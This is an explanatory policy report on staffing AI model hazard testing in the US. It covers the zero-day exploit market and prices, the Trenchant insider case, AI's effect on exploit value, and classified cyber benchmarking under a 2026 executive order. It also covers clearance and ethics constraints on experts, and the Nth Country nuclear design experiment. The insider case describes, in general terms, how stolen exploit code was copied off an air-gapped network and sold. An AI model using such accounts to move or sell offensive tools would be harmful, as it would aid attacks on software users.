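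US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, has about 6,000 people in its operational teams. Many of them use tools that others built and may not be able to build such tools themselves. The command's budget for what it calls cyber weapon payloads was about $161 million in fiscal 2025, with an estimated $99 million for 2026. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus found that much of its spending goes on service contracts, in which companies supply engineers to build and maintain tools.

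Those companies range from large defence contractors, such as L3Harris and ManTech, to firms of a few people. Some individuals work alone and sell what they find. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them to governments, usually without telling the software's maker about the flaw. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), a study for the Washington-based Atlantic Council, cites Google's finding that commercial vendors to governments were behind about half of the zero-day exploits it detected in use in 2023 and 2024. The true share could be higher or lower, because the best exploits go undetected.

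Google, Apple and Microsoft employ people with the same skills as offensive cyber specialists to find and fix flaws in their own products. These companies dislike the exploit trade because it depends on flaws in their products staying unfixed.

AI developers are the newest employers of offensive cyber specialists. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) writes that many of the best offensive researchers now work for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where they train models on what they know. She runs Margin Research, an exploit research company, so she is well placed to notice who has left the industry. She gives no numbers, though, so "many of the best" could mean a dozen people or several hundred.

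### How people and exploits move between them

Offensive cyber specialists typically start in government and move to a contractor. Peter Williams worked for the Australian Signals Directorate from around 2007 to the mid-2010s and then joined Linchpin Labs, according to Lawfare. In 2018, the American contractor L3Harris bought Linchpin and another exploit developer, Azimuth Security, and merged them into Trenchant, which Williams eventually ran. Governments therefore train some of the specialists whose work they later buy from contractors, presumably at a much higher price.

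DeSombre Bernsen argues that agencies in both the United States and China now depend on private suppliers because their internal supply has shrunk while demand has grown. She describes the American market as inefficient. Sellers alternate between large contracts and none. Former officials act as middlemen, which raises prices and reduces trust between buyers and sellers. Agencies prefer to buy through large prime contractors, so a two-person firm with an excellent exploit may need a prime contractor or a middleman to reach the customer.

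These arrangements partly replace individual clearances. If a contractor with cleared staff handles the classified side of an operation, the researcher who found the flaw doesn't need to know who the target is. This lets the United States use foreign talent, which DeSombre Bernsen says it relies on for zero-day work. The country invests little in training, mostly for defence, and China has far more domestic hackers.

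An AI developer can use the same division of labour. A foreign researcher without a clearance can judge whether a model's exploit works, and a cleared colleague can later ask an agency whether it resembles anything in classified files. This stops working if foreign staff lose access to the model, as they did at Anthropic in June 2026.

Much of the public evidence on this market comes from a small circle of people. DeSombre Bernsen wrote the Atlantic Council study, co-wrote the Dartmouth report and had earlier published research with d'Antoine's company. The Dartmouth participants spoke on condition of anonymity, and some had an interest in the government buying more from the private sector. Their description of how contracts work is probably reliable, since they negotiate them, but their view that private firms could supply much more than the government now buys deserves more caution.

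### What exploits and specialists cost

Brokers' advertised prices for exploits have risen steeply. Crowdfense, a broker in Dubai, offered up to $3 million for a full phone exploit in 2019. By 2024 it was offering up to $9 million for one that arrives by text message and requires no action from the phone's owner, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. SC Magazine's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists the broker's offers for other targets, and ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, later listed the same top prices for iPhone and Android exploits.

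Brokers' price lists are advertisements, and a broker may never pay the top price. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks the evidence for each reported figure and treats these lists only as offers. It rates press reports with named sources as more reliable, such as the report that Azimuth received $900,000 for getting into the iPhone of a gunman in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting.

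The table sets some of these prices beside what employers pay specialists.

| What the buyer gets | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone exploit | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| Android exploit | Up to $5 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| Chrome browser exploit | Up to $3 million | Crowdfense's offer |
| Report of an iPhone exploit chain, so that Apple can fix it | Up to $2 million before bonuses | Apple's offer from October 2025 |
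| Access to the San Bernardino iPhone | $900,000 | Reported sale |
| A year of work from a senior Trenchant manager | About $560,000 to $750,000 | Estimate from prosecutors' total |
| A year of work from an AI developer's chemical weapons specialist | $245,000 to $285,000 | Anthropic's advertised salary |
| A year of work from a senior civil servant | A little under $200,000 | Usual legal limit |

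The Trenchant estimate is based on the pay of Williams, who earned more than $2.25 million from the company between 2022 and 2025. It is a range because that total could cover three years or four. The pay advertised for Anthropic's chemical weapons post is only a rough guide to what AI developers pay exploit specialists. Those specialists may well earn more, and the advertised figure may not include shares.

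The top offer for an iPhone exploit, $7 million, equals 35 years of a civil servant's maximum salary. The temptation to leave government is weaker than that comparison suggests, because a researcher may spend a year on an exploit chain and then lose it to a software update just before the sale. A salary at an AI company carries none of that risk, so it may be a better offer than the broker's for someone tired of irregular contracts.

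Cyber Command's entire 2026 payload budget would buy only 14 iPhone exploits at $7 million each, not counting brokers' margins or engineers' pay.

### Cuts at the NSA and CISA

The two main civilian employers of American government cyber specialists shrank in 2025. Press reports that spring described a plan to cut up to 2,000 civilian jobs at the NSA, and by December the agency had reportedly met that target. The size of the NSA's workforce is classified, so outsiders can't work out what share of it left. In April 2025, President Trump also dismissed General Timothy Haugh, who led the NSA and Cyber Command.

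The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began 2025 with roughly 3,400 employees and lost about a third of them during the year. The roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 would replace only about a quarter of those losses. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency.

CISA probably lost few exploit developers, because its work is defensive. Its staff losses matter more for the cyber scenarios described earlier, such as an attack on industrial control systems, where a tester needs to know how power companies and water plants run their equipment in practice. The NSA may have lost some of the scarcest specialists in the field, but neither agency has published a breakdown of its losses by skill. Some of those who left may now test models for AI companies, in which case their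 departure helped AI testing.

### The Trenchant case

In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison for selling Trenchant's tools to a Russian broker. He had stolen eight exploit components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant had built them for sale only to the US government and selected allies.

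The fullest account is *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, in journalist Kim Zetter's newsletter Zero Day. Trenchant kept its code on a network not connected to the internet. Williams copied the code onto a portable drive, moved it to his own computer, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sent it to the broker under the name John Taylor.

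He signed a separate contract for each tool. The first was worth about $240,000, and one in December 2023 promised $2 million. Another, for $500,000, was split into $300,000 up front and two instalments of $100,000. Later payments generally depended on the code still working. Altogether the contracts promised about $4 million, an average of $500,000 per tool, but the court records confirm only about $1.3 million in payments.

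Williams told the FBI that he estimated just two of the tools were worth about $35 million to Trenchant. A firm may earn far more from a tool than a thief can, because it can sell the tool to several allied governments and charge them for years of updates. Prosecutors asked for $35 million in restitution, and Zero Day later reported that the judge ordered $10 million on top of the $1.3 million Williams already owed.

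Trenchant failed to catch Williams partly because he was so senior. When the company learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, it put him in charge of overseeing the internal inquiry. It suspended and later fired another employee, who denies leaking anything. Williams kept selling, and in June 2025 he signed the $500,000 contract days before he met FBI agents to discuss the theft. He confessed later that summer when they confronted him with the evidence.

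The broker, Operation Zero, had once advertised payments of up to $20 million for phone exploits, SecurityWeek reported. It resold some of the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user. The US Treasury sanctioned the firm and its owner on the day of the sentencing, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury sanctions Russian exploit broker Operation Zero*.

Williams must have passed intelligence vetting to work at the Australian Signals Directorate, but the vetting didn't prevent the thefts a decade later. His lawyer pointed out that the tools were "commercial products" and not classified, and the charges were for stealing trade secrets. A company can own an extremely dangerous exploit that no government has classified, so a security clearance covers only part of the risk in this field.

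AI developers now face a similar risk. A specialist who tests a strong model may see working attacks on popular software before its makers have fixed the flaws, and could sell those attacks. A developer could require two specialists to be present whenever someone handles such an attack, but that would double the specialist hours the test takes. The developer could also have someone outside the team investigate any leak, but in a field this small, that person might have to come from a competitor or an intelligence agency.

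### What AI is doing to the trade

In October 2025, the Dartmouth participants thought that AI might make exploits cheaper to develop but had not yet produced a public leap. That view is out of date, because within a year Astra had produced its browser exploit and models were finding so many flaws that software makers struggled to fix them all.

d'Antoine calls the result the "half-day". This is a zero-day exploit in a product that AI models search so heavily that somebody else will probably find the flaw soon. It works as well as any other, but only for a short time.

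Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, treats an exploit's value as the payoff a particular buyer expects from lasting access, minus the costs of finding the flaw, building the attack, maintaining it and risking discovery. The price therefore depends heavily on how long the exploit lasts. Suppose access to a certain phone is worth $100,000 a month to an agency, and a team spends $600,000 developing the exploit. If the exploit lasts a year, the access is worth $1.2 million and the team can make a good profit. If the phone's maker fixes the flaw after three months, the access is worth $300,000 and the team loses half its money. If AI cuts the development cost to $100,000, even the three-month exploit becomes profitable.

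On those figures (all assumed), a researcher who spends months perfecting one attack by hand loses work to a team that produces many quickly. d'Antoine also expects this, and thinks working alone towards one big sale is probably no longer a viable business. DeSombre Bernsen found in 2025 that governments could almost never be sure they had exclusive access to a capability, because different researchers were increasingly finding the same flaws. Models trained on similar data and used on the same products seem likely to make such overlap more common.

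The change has also affected companies that pay for reports of flaws. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million in October 2025, according to an announcement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program* (2025). By August 2026 it had announced a pause in the programme, which d'Antoine links to the difficulty of fixing flaws as fast as AI finds them. If other companies do the same, independent researchers will lose a legal source of income, and some may look for jobs at AI developers or sell the flaws they find to brokers instead.

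Routine skills are probably losing value fastest. A model can read code for suspicious patterns, write a program that triggers a crash and try thousands of variations overnight. Telling which results matter remains difficult. Ellis distinguishes between a defect, a building block for an attack, a full chain and actual access to a target, and argues that people who confuse them get the price wrong. AI testers can make the same mistake if they count defects, since 1,000 of them may include no usable attack and a single one may provide a way into every phone of a certain type.

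Suppose software discards 950 of the 1,000 reports because they are duplicates or have no effect. If a specialist needs four hours to judge each of the other 50, she will spend 200 hours on them, more than the 160 hours assumed earlier for all the red-teaming in a biology assessment. A stronger model might sort its own reports more accurately and leave her fewer to read, but those would also be harder to judge.

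d'Antoine believes vulnerability researchers will become more important as AI spreads. She has a commercial reason to think so, since her company employs them. For AI testing, at least, her prediction seems right for now. It took experts to spot the missing protections in Astra's browser test. A developer could eventually automate that particular check, but somebody would first have to know that the protections mattered.

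### The request to limit cryptography research

Breaking cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, takes different skills from attacking a browser. It mainly needs mathematicians, and the NSA has long been one of the largest employers of mathematicians in the United States.

On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. The Times relied on people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

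Two days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. They announced no pause, and argued that testing models this way gives defenders time to act.

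VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the labs to pause and that it was unclear whether all of them did. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. On 8 December the NSA said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The NSA's statement is compatible with such a request, since an agency could ask for limits on one line of research without thinking of that as slowing AI.

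Some outsiders know part of what the companies found. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his firm had been briefed but couldn't give all the details. He advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, the two methods behind most secure web traffic, could be at risk.

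A small team would make theft less likely, but it would leave fewer people to check the results. Under the reported arrangement, a university mathematician couldn't see a model's attack on a cipher unless she joined the team, even if she were the best person to judge whether the attack could work at full scale. The companies would then depend on the NSA's mathematicians for a second opinion, and the agency needs the same people to move the government's systems to the new standards.

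## Which government duties compete for these specialists?

The US government borrows many of its AI model testers from agencies that hired them to watch foreign networks, maintain nuclear weapons or study disease. They test models in addition to those duties. Critics complain that too few experts exist, and also that the government dismissed or misassigned experts it already had. Much of the evidence supports only the second claim.

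### How CAISI borrows experts

CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Gold in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, an August 2026 CNN report. If they were spread evenly over its six teams, the team covering pathogens, toxins and nerve agents would have about five people.

CAISI gets extra help from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs and which its predecessor set up in November 2024. The founding members were the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Each lends expertise and equipment, and they work together to develop tests and to red-team models, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

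By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. A slide presentation from March 2026 (NIST, 2026) lists only six members, though it may count departments and their branches differently. Neither source gives the number of people on loan or their hours. Borrowed experts presumably still answer to their own managers, who can call them back when other work becomes urgent.

CAISI's agreements with developers give these experts models to test. In a notice about its expanded agreements, NIST (2026) said that developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Gold reports that CAISI removed the notice a few days later at the White House's request because it would conflict with an order President Trump was about to sign.

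The table shows the main bodies involved after that order and some of the other work that needs the same people.

| Body | Part in model testing | Competing work |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Leads unclassified evaluations and chairs TRAINS | Assessing Chinese models, writing guidance and standards |
| NSA | Helps run the classified cyber benchmark; its director decides which models qualify for review | Foreign intelligence, protecting military networks |
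| CISA | Helps run the benchmark and the review programme | Defending civilian agencies and infrastructure |
| Treasury | Helps run the benchmark and the review programme | Coordinating repairs to software flaws, protecting banks |
| Energy Department and its laboratories | Lend scientists and secure facilities through TRAINS | Nuclear weapons, AI for scientific research |
| NIH | Lends biologists through TRAINS | Medical research, including work on outbreaks |

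### What the June 2026 order added

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" to test and compare models' hacking abilities. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it, after consulting CISA and White House officials.

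The order also called for a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of important infrastructure can prepare. The public may therefore get the model well over 30 days after the government does. The order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence.

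The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. Trump didn't order an equivalent for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, so specialists in those fields still depend mainly on CAISI, TRAINS and agencies' separate arrangements with developers.

The administration doesn't plan to publish the framework, and the covered models, thresholds and trusted partners are among the details still unknown, according to Fortune (2026). Sources told Axios that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to every model on the market. He didn't say whether any developer had supplied an unreleased one, DiMolfetta reported.

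Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents. The government refused to hand them over despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government withheld all 30 records it found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that these include the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by another law and certain privileged internal documents.

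CAISI has become less open too. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asks about reports that officials told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That seems too broad, since the centre did release an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring uplift. Outsiders mostly lack the centre's findings on American models.

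### Why this takes cleared people

A hacking test can help attackers if it reveals which flaws the NSA knows about, so there are good reasons to classify some of the tasks. Everyone who writes those tasks, checks a surprising result or explains it to the NSA's director then needs a clearance. According to Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, jobs at the NSA generally require full clearances, often with access to compartmented intelligence and a polygraph, and the process can take a year or more. The government can't wait that long for new staff if a developer gives it 30 days with a model.

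If five developers each submitted four models a year for the full 30 days, government reviews would total 600 days a year, with an average of 1.6 models under review at once. Assuming each review needed ten cleared people full time, this would occupy about 16 people on average, and three overlapping reviews would occupy 30, as many as CAISI's entire staff. The real number could be much lower, because not every release will qualify and software can run many cyber tests once someone has written them.

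Developers may need cleared staff as well. The agencies are supposed to share assessments with them "as appropriate", but an engineer without a clearance might learn only that her model crossed the threshold, not which task it completed, so she might not know what to fix. The government could reduce the problem by classifying only the most revealing tasks, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has done this.

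All of this could create a shortage of cleared testers even if the number of good hackers stayed the same. A security researcher who could have worked on an unclassified test in May might have been unable to work on its classified replacement in August.

### Should civilians or intelligence agencies lead?

The administration was divided over this question before Trump signed the order. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, May 2026) reported on a plan to give intelligence agencies a larger role. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, had proposed a large evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies.

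Supporters of the plan argue that a model able to find and exploit software flaws is a national security matter, and that the intelligence agencies know the most about such attacks. The agencies also already have cleared staff and secure computers. Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate voluntarily with intelligence agencies. Lawfare noted that CAISI had a head start in building the expertise and infrastructure for testing models. Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, a member of Congress, also wanted Commerce to have a role. OpenAI argued for putting evaluation under a civilian agency.

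Some officials told CNN that CAISI was the only agency properly staffed for the work and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate it. CAISI is not well staffed, with only 30 people, but its evaluators may have more practice at testing models than most NSA hackers. The secrecy objection is stronger, because results that most of a developer's engineers can't read are of limited use in making the model safer.

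The NSA may also have a conflict of interest, because it judges whether AI models are too good at hacking while wanting a capable hacking model for its own use. It is experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to a New York Times report that DiMolfetta cites. That experience should make its testers better, but it may also tempt the agency to keep what it learns to itself.

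Testing should probably be divided among agencies by hazard. The NSA can judge an exploit, but no one has claimed that it has much expertise in growing viruses, and moving all testing there would leave biologists at NIH and the Energy Department's laboratories further from the decisions. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, named the Energy Department, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies as places that could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The national laboratories have experts in all three, but the June order gave the Energy Department no task.

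The dispute has also wasted some of the expertise the government has. Gold reports that the White House told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. The second instruction is odd because CAISI chairs the taskforce through which agencies share their experts. CNN's sources are anonymous and the report doesn't say how long the restrictions lasted, but if the sources are right, the restrictions made CAISI less effective without anyone leaving.

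By October the White House was planning to take three senior officials from the centre, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. The move might give the centre more influence, but it would also take about a tenth of its staff. The same month Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy, which makes a purely civilian lead look less likely.

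### The White House biosecurity team

By the end of President Biden's term in January 2025, as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. They coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. After Trump returned to office, cuts and reorganisations shrank the team, and at times nobody there worked on biosecurity full time. Former officials gave this account anonymously to the Washington Post in August 2026, in a story The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*.

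The people who filled in included a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, an Air Force doctor, two CIA employees who presumably had clearances but had little expertise in the field, and a junior fellow who had no clearance and so couldn't read classified files, regardless of how much biology he or she knew. None of the five seems to have been an adequate replacement for a team of specialists.

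A White House official replied that the administration had a "clear and ongoing" commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks and had been developing policy for more than a year. The official also called the Biden-era policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on it. That is a fair argument about the policy, but the official didn't address the questions about staffing. Trump had wanted a revised policy on screening buyers of genetic material by August 2025, but it hadn't appeared a year later. The lack of staff may have contributed to the delay.

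This is the clearest evidence that the government lost experts it already had. It is weak evidence that the country has too few, because the former team members still have their expertise. Some may have returned to other agencies, as White House staff on loan usually do, and may now be more available for laboratory work. The former officials may also be biased in the team's favor, but at least three of them gave consistent accounts, and the White House didn't dispute the numbers.

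The team's main job was coordination, so its loss probably didn't remove many people who would have graded a model's answers. The loss harms testing less directly, because somebody at the White House has to know enough biology to set priorities when two agencies want the same virologist or a developer warns of a worrying result. OpenAI has recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and such briefings are less useful if few of the officials present can challenge the company's account.

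### Outbreaks, foreign intelligence and urgent repairs

The White House also removed everyone from its pandemic office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026. Responding to an outbreak requires many of the people who would be best at testing AI models on dangerous viruses. Scientists who can work safely with Ebola may have to test samples, study how the virus is changing or help assess treatments. Few American laboratories are equipped to handle the virus. A manager who has to choose will rightly assign these scientists to patient samples rather than chatbot transcripts.

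Emergencies of this kind are hard to plan around. If an outbreak takes half of a group of 12 cleared biologists for three months, the group loses only an eighth of its time over the year. But a developer with a model due for release in those months has just six people to ask, and they may all specialize in bacteria, leaving no one who specializes in viruses.

Intelligence work competes with AI risk assessment for people who study weapons programmes. An analyst who knows why a foreign programme failed can choose realistic threat scenarios for AI risk assessments, but her employer wants her to track what that country is doing now. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, analysts who follow Iran's nuclear programme presumably had little time for anything else. In a June memorandum, the president directed the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise collecting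 and analysing information about foreign AI, which requires people who understand both intelligence work and AI models.

In July the director's office made further cuts. It dismissed some staff but ordered a larger number of intelligence officers back to their home agencies, a person familiar with the matter told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An officer sent back to the NSA may end up closer to model testing than before, but one sent to a job unrelated to her specialism is as unavailable as if she had left. The public accounts don't give enough detail to distinguish these cases.

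In cyber security, the June order itself creates competing work. It gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the government's networks and set up a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, confirms them and coordinates repairs. CISA has since told civilian agencies to deal with the highest-risk flaws within three days. The people who can confirm that a flaw is serious are often the ones who can judge a model's exploit, and they will usually put work with a three-day deadline first.

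Besides losing about a third of its staff, CISA moved 70 people, about 2% of its workforce before the cuts, to other Homeland Security offices over about a year. Its then acting director confirmed to Congress that the 70 had been reassigned, according to Briefly's *CISA's acting chief says 70 staff were reassigned to other DHS offices*. By June 2026, CISA was planning to hire a few hundred people, Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported. Since CISA had to rehire so soon after large cuts, its own decisions probably caused at least part of its shortage.

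### Why employed experts can't simply help a developer

Suppose an AI developer asks an NIH virologist to spend 16 hours of her own time red-teaming a model. Federal ethics rules forbid outside work that conflicts with her official duties, and many agencies require written approval first. NIH also generally bars its staff from consulting for drug and biotechnology companies. An AI developer may not count as one, though this becomes less clear as developers sell more tools for biological research.

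If the agency approves, she has to keep the two jobs separate. It is a crime for federal employees to take part in a government matter that affects their own financial interests or those of an outside employer. Even as a consultant, she would normally have to stay out of government matters involving the developer for a year after the work ends, unless her agency decides otherwise. If the developer releases four models a year, 16 hours of consulting could keep her from helping the government test the next four.

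The law also generally forbids her to represent the developer before a federal agency, even without pay, so she couldn't present her findings to CAISI on the developer's behalf. Nor can she use non-public government information to help the developer. If NIH assigns her to the test as part of her job, most of these restrictions no longer apply, but then the developer can't pay her for the work.

These rules make experts harder to use, but there are good reasons for them. An NSA official who earned consulting fees from a developer shouldn't help decide whether its model is covered. The rules seem harder to justify for the virologist, since a small fee is unlikely to change her opinion about a cell culture, but the agency would struggle to write a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

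Secrecy agreements create another delay, known as prepublication review. People who have had access to compartmented intelligence must submit any writing that might draw on it for review before showing it to anyone not authorised to see it. This duty extends beyond books and articles, and could cover a former weapons analyst's written comments on a model's answers. The standard agreement gives the agency up to 30 working days to respond, or about six weeks, which is longer than the 30 days the government has with a covered model.

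In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he hadn't submitted for prepublication review, although the government didn't argue that the book contained secrets. A careful retired analyst might therefore refuse a day's consulting even if she expected to say nothing classified.

Specialists who leave government are free of its limits on outside work but face other restrictions, mostly on contact with the government. They may never represent a company to the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, that they worked on personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their last year in government. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. An NSA tester who joined Anthropic could therefore red-team its next model immediately but might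 have to let a colleague discuss an earlier evaluation with the NSA.

Moving to a foreign institute is harder. Under a law passed in 2022, some former intelligence employees must wait 30 months before doing national security work for a foreign government. An NSA exploit specialist who wanted to join Britain's AISI might have to wait longer than the roughly 29 months between AISI's launch and its testing of Mythos.

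Many of the federal conflict-of-interest laws don't apply directly to scientists who work for contractors at the energy laboratories, but their employers have their own rules on outside work, and their secrecy duties are just as strict. A developer can pay a laboratory to do a project if the Energy Department agrees that it won't interfere with the department's programmes. This avoids paying an individual official, but the laboratory still has to take the scientist off other work.

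## Can experts without clearances do the work?

Agencies can seldom spare their cleared specialists, but experts who work from the open literature can probably do most of the biological and cyber work in a hazard assessment, and a good deal of the chemistry. They can do much less to assess a nuclear weapon design, because they have no lawful way to learn, from reading or experiment, whether it would work.

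### Attackers don't have clearances either

A terrorist group can't read the files of an old state weapons programme, so it has to start from journals, textbooks and chatbots, as does an expert without a clearance. If an experienced virologist reads a model's plan and can't see how to make it work, an amateur group with the same plan would probably fail too. This argument is weaker for hostile governments, which have secret files of their own.

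Biology suits this approach because so little of it is secret. Since 1985, American policy has been to leave the results of basic research unrestricted as far as possible. Scientists have even published how they reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Experts who work from the open literature are also much easier to find. Under the earlier assumptions about American pathogen researchers, about 12 people with clearances could spare time for AI testing, compared with 178 if clearances and citizenship weren't required.

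Including experts without clearances gives a developer a larger pool, so it can ask for several opinions. If each expert has a 60% chance of noticing a particular mistake, and they work independently, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three will notice it. But extra opinions from these experts don't help with a mistake that only a classified file would reveal.

### What they could miss

Suppose a model suggests six ways around a production problem, and a state programme once secretly proved that one of them works. An expert who knows only the open literature may find all six plausible. An attacker wouldn't know which one works either, but could try them one at a time. At two months per attempt, finding it would take seven months on average. If none of the six worked, the attacker would spend a year and get nothing. The expert can't tell whether one of the six works or none does.

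An expert without a clearance may also misjudge which obstacle matters most. Suppose she gives each of a plan's ten steps a 90% chance of success, which gives the whole plan about a 35% chance. Classified files show that one of the steps failed nine times out of ten, so the true figure is about 4%, a ninth of her estimate. If a later model makes that step as reliable as the others, the true figure rises to 35%, but she reports no change because her estimate was already 35%.

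Experts without clearances can't see intelligence about who is trying to get these weapons. They may spend weeks assessing a pathogen that no known group has considered and leave out one that a group is buying equipment for. Court records and studies of past attacks help, but they mostly describe people investigators have already caught.

But classified information can be wrong. In 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A cleared assessor who trusted that judgement would have done worse than a sceptical outsider.

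### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret experiment to see if a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources (Frank, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, 1967). This was a few months before China's first nuclear test, and American analysts were worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

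David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished doctorates in physics, started half-time that May. Robert Selden, a physicist serving in the Army, joined them in March 1965 and worked full-time. Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Dobson's research had been on radioactive decay, Pipkorn's on iron under high pressure and Selden's on liquid helium. Altogether they spent three person-years on the project.

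They could read anything public and ask for help with computing and other technical work. If they wanted an experiment done, they described it in writing to a committee, and senior laboratory staff replied with the result it would have given. The rules let them assume that a factory could make any material into any shape, so the exercise tested design and not manufacturing.

Livermore gave the physicists Q clearances but told them to avoid classified information. They needed the clearances because any weapon design they produced would immediately be Restricted Data.

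James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who handled the physicists' technical questions, worried that colleagues would reveal information through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions", so the committee communicated only in writing. The physicists also kept a record of possible leaks. Dobson once walked away from a colleague who had begun telling him about thermonuclear weapons. Another time, a secretary hurried round collecting notices for a seminar because someone had distributed them too early. The physicists hadn't attended the seminar, but they learned from the fuss that its subject was important to the laboratory.

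They chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because they found it a more interesting problem. They completed a first design in December 1965 and a final one in 1966, and the laboratory tested it on paper in April 1967.

Two Livermore physicists, Eby and Germain, critiqued the design using computer codes that the designers didn't have. Their detailed calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures, and they thought the designers' confidence in the expected size of the explosion was unwarranted. But the design would have worked. Dobson later recalled Frank telling the designers that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

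By that account, Dobson and Selden learned the verdict only after their final briefing at Livermore, which would have been in 1968. Frank's preface suggests that they received the test results earlier, soon after the experiment ended. Either way, they had already concluded from their own work that the design was credible without a test, but they needed people with access to the secrets to confirm it.

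The results were classified, except for the facts that Dobson and Selden had used public sources and had succeeded. They briefed the CIA, the State Department, Los Alamos and others, and State Department officials needed clearances for weapons design information to attend. In the versions of the results released since, the Energy Department has withheld even the bibliography, which lists publications that anyone could once have read.

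The experiment is good evidence that people without secret knowledge can work out what an attacker would need to, and just as good evidence that they can't judge whether their own answers are right. An uncleared physicist who reviews a model's bomb design today is in much the same position as Dobson and Selden before their briefing. She can check it against published physics, but not against the weapons laboratories' computer codes or test results.

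The Nth Country Experiment doesn't show that a terrorist group could build a bomb. Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also never had to obtain plutonium. The laboratory estimated that the facilities to produce it would cost $60 million and take several hundred people to run.

### Tests by open-literature experts

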